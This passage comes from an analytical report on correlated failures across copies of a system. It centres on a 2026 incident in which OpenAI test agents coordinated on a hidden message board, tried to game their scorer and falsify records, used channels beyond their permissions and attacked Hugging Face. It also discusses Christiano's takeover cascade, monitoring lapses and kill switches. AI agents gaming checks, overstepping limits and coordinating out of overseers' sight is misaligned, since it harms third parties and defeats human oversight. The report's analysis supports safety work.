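The growth probably slowed because the board could attract only agents that were running at the time and had a reason to look for it. OpenAI launched the agents in batches, and the number on the board jumped when new batches started on 10 and 11 July. The doubling-time formula is therefore a poor guide to this incident after the first few hours.

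### Who joined

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board. Even if there were only 20,000, the 1,200 on the board made up 6 percent of the total and the 700 attackers made up 3.5 percent.

The agents that did use the board had often received tasks that nobody could solve as intended. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says that 198 of the 898 tasks (22 percent) had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. Agents with more time to work were also more likely to take part.

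An impossible task is an individual trigger because it affects only the agents that receive it. Many agents probably found the board because they were all stuck and started searching the same places for a workaround. The messages then gave them something to do together.

More than 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack took part in it, though some may have done so only briefly. This doesn't mean that 90 percent of all copies would have joined, because these agents had already spent hours in a group that was mostly looking for ways to cheat on the test.

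But agents already on the board needed little prompting to join the attack. Participation rose from about 20 percent to more than 90 percent on 11 July, after news of the first success appeared. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined around the busiest hour. It classified 97 as wanting information about how the test was scored and 25 as following an assignment from another agent. Most needed no instruction, because they were already pursuing the same goal and the attack seemed to offer a way to reach it. The post about the first success acted much like a shared trigger for the agents already on the board.

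The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. At least one declined to take part for that reason, but this was rare.

The evidence has serious gaps. The three investigators, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from the safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the dates they could cover, supplied the data and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important without a note in the text. They received about 1,300 transcripts, almost all from agents that had interacted with the board, so they could not study why other agents stayed away from it. They also could not run the research model that accounted for about 95 percent of the agents involved.

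The investigators also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, which were too long for three people to read. Instances of that model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it misled them. The counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than the accounts of motives, because the counts depend less on the model's judgment.

### Nine weeks of early signs

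OpenAI's own account goes back further and includes the events of May. The independent investigation did not cover those events, so the company is the only source for them.

| Date | Sign | Response at the time | Time before the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent with an impossible task tries to get round its restrictions | None described | 64 days |
| 12–13 May | Agents begin leaving notes for one another | None described | About 60 days |
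| 26 May | Agents reach the internet | A team sees some of this activity at around this time | 46 days |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert | Staff trace it to ExploitGym but let the test continue | 14 days |
| 4 July | Heavy use by agents makes a shared service fail | OpenAI rebuilds the service and resumes testing on 7 July | 7 days |

The first signs came from training runs on harmless tasks, including completing a spreadsheet. Someone would have had to recognise that an agent looking for a missing file and an agent attacking a server could share an underlying flaw. This was much easier by 27 June, because the responders had found both the improvised message board and the test producing the activity. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise the board's significance, which is partly a problem of escalation. It acknowledges that some early signals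 could have led to an earlier response.

The rebuild in early July erased the old messages, but agents began leaving new ones within about a day of the restart. OpenAI had not changed the model's behavior or removed the impossible tasks. Training had also rewarded some of this behavior, because agents sometimes got better results by using tools and channels they were not supposed to use.

The main board existed for about 54 hours before the attack on Hugging Face began. OpenAI responded to an alert at 12:03 on 19 July and began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. That response would have been quick enough if someone had noticed the new board on its first or second day. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, though it is easier to design a monitor for an incident that has already happened.

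The alert came eight days after the attack began and concerned new activity inside OpenAI's own systems. The company didn't connect that activity to the attack until 20 July. Most of the attackers had stopped on 12 July, including all 11 agents that a classifier had identified as the main coordinators. The investigators suspect that an outside process stopped them but don't know what it was. OpenAI had not yet noticed the attack, so the timing was probably luck.

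In early July, OpenAI removed the messages the agents had written but left the agents' behavior unchanged. A week later, most of the agents stopped, but their messages remained. On 19 July, agents running a different model found material from the earlier activity and used it to regain access to an internal system. To end the spread, the company had to deal with both the messages and the agents.

### Christiano's cascade

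In *What failure looks like* (2019), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a much larger version of this problem. He argued that training can produce AI systems that try to gain influence and behave well as long as this serves them. Some would fail visibly on a small scale, and people would probably correct those failures before they became serious. Meanwhile, society would hand more of its work to automated systems, until it could no longer recover if many of them failed together.

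At that point the systems' incentives would change. A system that misbehaves alone can expect people to shut it down, but it may succeed if many others misbehave at the same time. Christiano thought the most likely trigger was a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. The shock would make a few systems fail, and their failures would make conditions stranger for the rest, causing more to fail. In this report's terms, the failures would start with a shared trigger and then spread from copy to copy.

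The July incident supports parts of this argument. Hundreds of instances changed what they were doing within hours of one discovery, although many had recognised that it was outside their task. Together they also did things that the investigators doubt any one of them could have done alone.

However, the agents did not wait for a good moment to act. They left notes for two months, overloaded a service and worked where OpenAI's staff could have read everything they wrote. Many looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, but in the cases the investigators saw, they reasoned about fooling the automated scorer, not people. They seem to have been trying to pass a test. Most of the agents OpenAI launched took no part.

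Weeks of early signs are therefore good evidence about agents that break rules whenever it helps with their current task, but much weaker evidence about systems that hold back until they can succeed, because those systems would produce few signs before the shock. The incident doesn't contradict the prediction, since Christiano also expected small failures to come first and this could be one of them.

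It does count against one step in Christiano's argument, where he expected people to deal with small failures well enough to prevent medium-sized ones, leaving nothing between minor trouble and catastrophe. OpenAI did not deal with the small failures in May and June, and a medium-sized one followed. This was bad for Hugging Face, but it was a much stronger warning than the notes in May.

People who have studied the incident disagree about how many more warnings to expect. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, calls it a warning shot that leaves time to act. One of the investigators, writing personally in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, thinks it might be the last warning. The answer depends on whether later models will still make their first attempts so openly, which no one can tell from this incident.

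A cascade like the one Christiano describes would also be harder to interrupt. AT&T could reduce the messages between its switches, and OpenAI could delete a message board. If automated systems disturb one another through markets, power supplies or the behavior of frightened people, there may be no single link to cut, and a doubling time of hours would leave very little time to look for one.

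## Detecting the flaw and stopping the fleet in time

The response time covers four steps: noticing the first failure, tracing its cause, deciding what to do and reaching every remaining copy. Any one of them can take up the whole warning window, and the slowest step has varied a lot between incidents.

### Where the time went

"Included" in this table means that only a combined time is known, and the cell to the left gives it.

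| Incident | Time available | Noticing | Tracing | Deciding | Reaching the copies | Step that used up the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet, 1954 | 88 days between crashes | Same day | Unfinished at the second crash | 1 day | Same day | Tracing |
| 737 MAX, 2018–19 | 132 days between crashes | Same day | About 9 days | Another 126 days | Same day | Deciding |
| Azure leap day, 2012 | 24 hours | 75 minutes | 83 minutes | 17 minutes | Included | None (21 hours left) |
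| Google Cloud, 2025 | Seconds | 2 minutes | 8 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | No usable window |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | At most 78 minutes | 78 minutes | Included | Included | Included | Almost no window |
| Slammer worm, 2003 | 6 months after the patch, then 10 minutes | Before the first infection | Before the first infection | Before the first infection | Unfinished after 6 months | Reaching |
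| 40,000-hour drives, 2020 | About 8 months | In advance | In advance | In advance | Apparently unfinished after 2 years | Reaching |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | No fixed end | 3 days | Not needed | Same day | 2 days | Noticing |
| Grok's instructions, 2025 | No fixed end | 16 hours | Included | Included | Included | Unknown |
| Claude's routing fault, 2025 | No fixed end | 30 days | Included | Included | 14 days | Noticing and tracing |
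| OpenAI's agents, 2026 | 64 days before the attack | Up to 50 days | Partial | Another 22 days | Same day | Noticing, then deciding |

Ordinary prompts kept triggering the chatbot failures until the company acted. Each day of delay did more harm, but a response would have been useful at any point.

Tracing the cause is the only step that owners can sometimes skip. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users before it understood the cause, because the problem had followed a recent change and the company still had the old version. BOAC had no earlier Comet to go back to, so although it could ground the fleet without a diagnosis, it needed one before it could safely fly the aircraft again.

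### A test copy that fails first

If the owners can make a test copy fail before any copy in service does, the response starts before anybody is at risk. For wear, this means giving the test copy more use than the rest of the fleet. How much more depends on the size of the fleet. With the Weibull distribution, $r$ test copies have their first failure at the same average time as $N$ copies in service if each test copy has had

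$$\left(\frac{N}{r}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

times as much use. For 1,000 copies and a shape $\beta$ of 4, a single test copy needs 5.6 times as much use just to break even, and ten test copies need 3.2 times as much. If lifetimes are more uniform, with a $\beta$ of 10, one test copy needs only twice as much. A test copy is therefore most useful for the designs whose first failure in service gives the least warning. It also has to match the fleet, which de Havilland's overloaded cabin section did not.

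Making the test copies older than the fleet doesn't help when triggers occur by chance, so the owners need to expose them to more triggers. If each of $r$ test copies gets $k$ times as much use as an ordinary copy, and the fleet has $N$ ordinary copies, the chance that a test copy fails first is $rk/(rk+N)$. Ten test copies in ordinary use, beside a fleet of 1,000, have a 1 percent chance of failing first. Running them 100 times faster than normal raises the chance to 50 percent, which is often easy for software but impossible for an airliner.

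Date triggers are the simplest case, because a test copy with its clock set a week ahead meets each one a week early. If Microsoft had kept a small Azure cluster running like this, new virtual machines there would have failed on 22 February 2012. When the real failure came a week later, the developers took less than half a day to find the flaw and start distributing a repair. The Zune would have needed a much longer lead, because a million owners had to install any correction themselves. A copy with the wrong date may not work with other systems, however, since they can reject its certificates or messages. For running-time counters, the owners can switch on a test copy before any other and never turn it off.

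Companies can also record real inputs and replay them through a new version before releasing it. A program can compare the old and new outputs and flag the differences for a person to review, which helps when bad answers look normal. But a replay covers only inputs that have already occurred. The British flight-plan system had handled 15 million plans before one stopped it. Replays are also less reliable for AI agents, because once the new version takes a different action, the recorded responses no longer match the ones it would have received.

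Good results from test copies deserve some caution. EPRI's *Protecting Against Digital Common-Cause Failure* (2010), a report from the American electricity industry's research institute, accepts past operation as evidence that a digital system is reliable only if there is enough of it, it applies to the same version under similar conditions, and the records are credible. Past operation with CrowdStrike's four earlier sets of rules did not meet the second condition, because none of them used the missing value.

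### Keeping triggers apart

The IAEA recommends staggering the startup of identical systems so that a failure triggered by elapsed time affects one of them at a time. It gives the same advice for maintenance, modifications and resets. EPRI adds that operators should wait long enough before repeating a change on the next system.

The interval is sufficient if the owners can notice a failure and stop within it. Suppose they change a fleet one group at a time, with a gap $g$ between groups, and need a time $R$ to notice a failure and halt the process. If the change makes copies fail immediately, the number of groups they lose is

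$$1+\left\lfloor \frac{R}{g} \right\rfloor,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. With ten groups of 100 copies, a one-day gap and a response time of 36 hours, they lose 200 copies. A two-day gap cuts the loss to 100. Making the first group smaller helps more: if it has ten copies and the gap is two days, they lose only ten. $R$ doesn't include tracing.

This applies to new data and settings as much as to new code, as the Google Cloud outage showed. It could also apply to a chatbot's standing instructions, which a company can change for 1 percent of conversations before changing them for the rest.

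Designers can remove some triggers altogether. A date such as 29 February can't cause a controller to fail if the controller doesn't track dates, and the IAEA suggests leaving out functions like this when a safety system doesn't need them.

Other triggers cannot be spread out over time. EPRI notes that conditions in a nuclear plant are likely to affect several systems at once, and it advises designers to focus on the parts of the software that respond to those conditions. An emergency is a trigger that reaches all the backup systems together, at the moment when they all have to work.

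### A stop that needs no diagnosis

Stopping a whole fleet is expensive, so people tend to wait for better evidence. If a stop costs $c$ and carrying on would cost $L$ if the suspicion is correct, the owners should stop when the probability that it is correct exceeds

$$\frac{c}{L}.$$

Suppose that if the flaw is real, carrying on would lose 1,000 copies, and that grounding the fleet does as much harm as losing 100. The owners should ground it if they are more than 10 percent sure the flaw is real. If they can instead switch off one suspect function, and doing so is only as harmful as losing one copy, they should do it once they are more than 0.1 percent sure. A narrow switch therefore lets them decide sooner as well as act faster. The switch has to exist before the failure, and somebody should test it regularly. Microsoft had never used its worldwide stop on Azure before the day it needed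 it.

For failures that spread in seconds or minutes, the switch has to be automatic. The simplest rule is to stop the fleet after a certain number of failures within a certain time. In the imaginary fleet of 1,000 copies, two isolated failures happen within 24 hours by chance about once every four years, but three happen only about once in 270 years. Waiting for the third failure would prevent nearly all false alarms, and would delay the stop by only about 35 minutes if failures were doubling every hour.

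One form of automatic stop is a watchdog, a timer that a program must keep resetting. If the program freezes, the timer runs out and puts the equipment into a safe state. The IAEA recommends a watchdog that doesn't depend on software. But a watchdog usually detects only a program that has stopped running normally, so a chatbot that gives dangerous advice would still reset it on schedule.

An automatic stop also needs a safe state, and an aircraft can't halt in the air the way a train can halt at a red signal. Where no safe state exists, stopping can itself cause damage, as it did when the British flight-plan system and its backup shut down. EPRI suggests a better arrangement, in which the backup monitors the main system and collects the information it would need to take over, without processing it. Such a backup would not have failed on the bad flight plan while waiting, though it would still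 have needed some way to set the plan aside when it took over.

### Urgent repairs

When the triggers are independent, the delay from a staged rollout matters less than critics often suggest, because few copies fail while waiting for the repair. The 1,000-copy fleet loses about 0.03 copies a day. If a hurried repair has a 1 percent chance of disabling every copy that receives it, sending it to the whole fleet at once would disable ten copies on average. Trying it on ten copies for a day first would lose an average of about 0.1 copies to the repair and another 0.03 to the delay.

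The objection is much stronger when failures spread. If ten copies have failed and the number doubles every hour, ten more will fail during a one-hour trial, which is about as bad as the risk from the repair. If the trial lasts two hours, 30 more will fail.

Owners can often avoid the choice by switching off the flawed function everywhere and then introducing the repair in stages. The repair needs stages because it is new code written in a hurry, whereas switching off the function returns copies to a state already tested. Microsoft handled the switch-off well on leap day in 2012, but it then repaired seven Azure clusters without staging and caused another outage.

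Switching off the flawed function doesn't work if people depend on it. Switching off a security program during an attack, or a medical device that keeps a patient alive, may be worse than risking a bad repair. A short trial of the repair on a few copies is probably still worthwhile in those cases, unless failures are multiplying faster than the trial can produce results.

### Different designs

Owners can also avoid giving every copy the same design. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write programs to the same specification and a system compares their answers. The method assumes that the teams make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested this with programs written individually by 27 students at two universities. Each program used radar data to decide whether to launch an anti-missile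 interceptor, and the researchers ran all of them on one million random tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst passed 99 percent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, whereas the published statistics imply that independent failures would have coincided on only about 126. Four students had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when precision is limited. Students from both universities made the shared mistakes, so similar teaching at one of them can't explain the result.

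Knight and Leveson concluded that the method might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless. They also warned that their result might not apply to other programs. In a follow-up, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how programmers work would do little to reduce shared faults.

Cost used to be the other main problem, since three versions cost about three times as much as one. AI has made extra versions much cheaper, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) points out. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with programs written by AI agents. Of the programs produced by 69 combinations of agent software, AI model and programming language, 48 passed a first screening of 200 tests. In the next million tests, 27 of the 48 never failed. Two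 or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

Most of the errors came from the part of the program that determines whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many of the AI agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them, especially when the points lie almost in a straight line. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three programming languages.

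The paper's totals fit a simple pattern in which 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 tests and two others share a different mistake that accounts for the remaining ten. If we assume the owners picked their programs at random, we can use this pattern to calculate how well different arrangements would cope with the main flaw.

| Arrangement | Chance that the main flaw defeats it |
|---|---|
| One program | 38% |
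| Three programs, majority decides | 31% |
| Two programs, stop if they disagree | 14% |
| Three programs, stop if any disagree | 5% |

Majority voting did little about the main flaw. Ron and colleagues are more positive, because voting cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million tests, but a single program that failed 10,469 tests accounts for about 218 of the 256 avoided failures. Voting is good at removing a program that is unlike the others, but it does not work well against a mistake that many of them share.

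Stopping the system whenever the programs disagree works much better, because one correct program is enough to expose the mistake. Detection is almost immediate, and nobody has to know which program is right. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that turned its signals red when two programs disagreed. But this method again requires a safe state, and every harmless disagreement also stops the system.

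A company could instead divide its fleet between two designs without comparing them. If each design has the same chance of a flaw, the expected loss doesn't change. But the chance of losing every copy to the same trigger would fall, from 38 to 14 percent for the main flaw in this experiment. If only one design failed, the company could also switch to the other.

The programs in this experiment shared a specification, and different designs offer no protection if the specification is wrong. According to EPRI, studies of nuclear plants and other industries suggest that specification errors are a prominent and perhaps dominant source of digital failures. EPRI prefers systems that do different jobs or measure different things, such as one that reacts to temperature and another that reacts to pressure. It also warns that maintaining several designs is harder, and that operators may not know what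 to do when two of them disagree.

The same problem arises when one AI model writes a program and another checks it. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives the chance that a flaw gets past both as

$$E[b]\,E[t]+\operatorname{Cov}(b,t),$$

where $b$ is the chance that the first model introduces a flaw in a particular task and $t$ is the chance that the second misses it. The first term, the product of the two averages, is the answer if the models' errors are unrelated. The covariance is positive if both models struggle with the same tasks. Suppose each fails 55 percent of the time on the hardest tenth of tasks and 5 percent of the time on the rest. Each then fails on 10 percent of tasks overall, so unrelated errors would let a flaw through 1 percent of the time, but the true figure is 3.25 percent. Ghanem argues that mathematical proofs and conventional analysis programs can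 restore independence for the kinds of fault they cover, because they don't learn from the same data as the models.

### What the law requires

Several laws now require AI companies to report serious incidents to the authorities. These were the main reporting deadlines in December 2026 for developers of the most capable models.

| Jurisdiction | First report due | In force? |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Yes, under a voluntary code that accompanies binding rules |
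| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes, since 1 January 2026 |
| New York | 72 hours | No, it starts on 1 January 2027 |

The European deadlines come from the EU's code of practice, as summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The two-day limit covers serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The binding rules for these models have applied since August 2025. The EU can enforce them from August 2026 for new models and from August 2027 for older ones, according to Hill's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

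A separate EU reporting duty covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or education. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives August 2026 as its starting date, but the EU has since postponed the underlying rules. The duty will therefore start in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank.

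California's 15-day deadline runs from the discovery of the incident, according to the text of the law published by CounselStack. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes New York's shorter deadline as one of the main differences between the two laws.

Many of the failures in the first table would not count as serious incidents under these laws, which don't cover the aircraft at all. But the comparison shows which kinds of failure a report could help with. Google Cloud's copies failed within seconds and Grok's bad instructions lasted 16 hours, so even a 24-hour deadline would have been too late for either. A report filed 15 days after the first 737 MAX crash would have come almost four months before the second.

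The agents at OpenAI fall in between. If the company had treated the alert of 27 June as a reportable incident, a 15-day deadline would have expired on 12 July, the day after the attack on Hugging Face began. A 72-hour deadline would have expired on 30 June, 11 days before the attack. But OpenAI didn't recognise how serious the alert was, so no reporting deadline would have helped. A deadline that runs from discovery wouldn't have helped with Claude's routing fault either, because the fault was discovered weeks after it began.

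A late report can still protect other people's copies, because models from different companies share some of their mistakes. An authority that receives several reports may also see a pattern that no single company could. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists this kind of early warning among the aims of the reporting duty for high-risk systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Office will receive incident reports from the companies it supervises directly, which should make patterns easier to find than if each country collected its own reports.

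None of this works unless the authority passes the warning on. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, California's Office of Emergency Services must send the governor and legislature an anonymised summary once a year. This may help lawmakers, but it is much too slow to warn another company with the same flaw. The first report under the EU code may also leave out data on near misses, which is some of the most useful evidence. This data is on act legal's list of required information, but not among the items it lists for the initial report.

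### Models that nobody can recall

Some developers let anyone download a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Angell and colleagues measured rare harmful answers in five models released this way. If such a model turns out to have a dangerous flaw, the developer can take down its own download page, but it can't delete the copies on other people's computers. It usually doesn't know who has them, and they can run without an internet connection.

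A built-in switch wouldn't solve this, because someone who controls both the weights and the software that runs them can remove it. Users also modify downloaded models and publish the results under new names, often with the flaw intact. The developer could withdraw permission to use the model, but that would affect only people who hear about it and choose to comply.

The developer can still publish a corrected version, as Microsoft did six months before the Slammer worm. Companies that run the model for many customers might install it within days, but others would take longer. If a million copies had the flaw and their owners replaced half of the remaining flawed copies each month, about 16,000 would be left after six months. Some people may keep the old version deliberately, especially if the flaw lets them get answers that the developer tried to block.

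One advantage of the lack of central control is that no company can damage every downloaded copy with one bad update. A faulty update like CrowdStrike's or GPT-4o's would spread only as fast as owners installed it. But a prompt that exploits a flaw can circulate online, and it will keep working on the old copies. The developer's best chance to deal with a dangerous flaw is therefore before the first download, when it still has the only copy.
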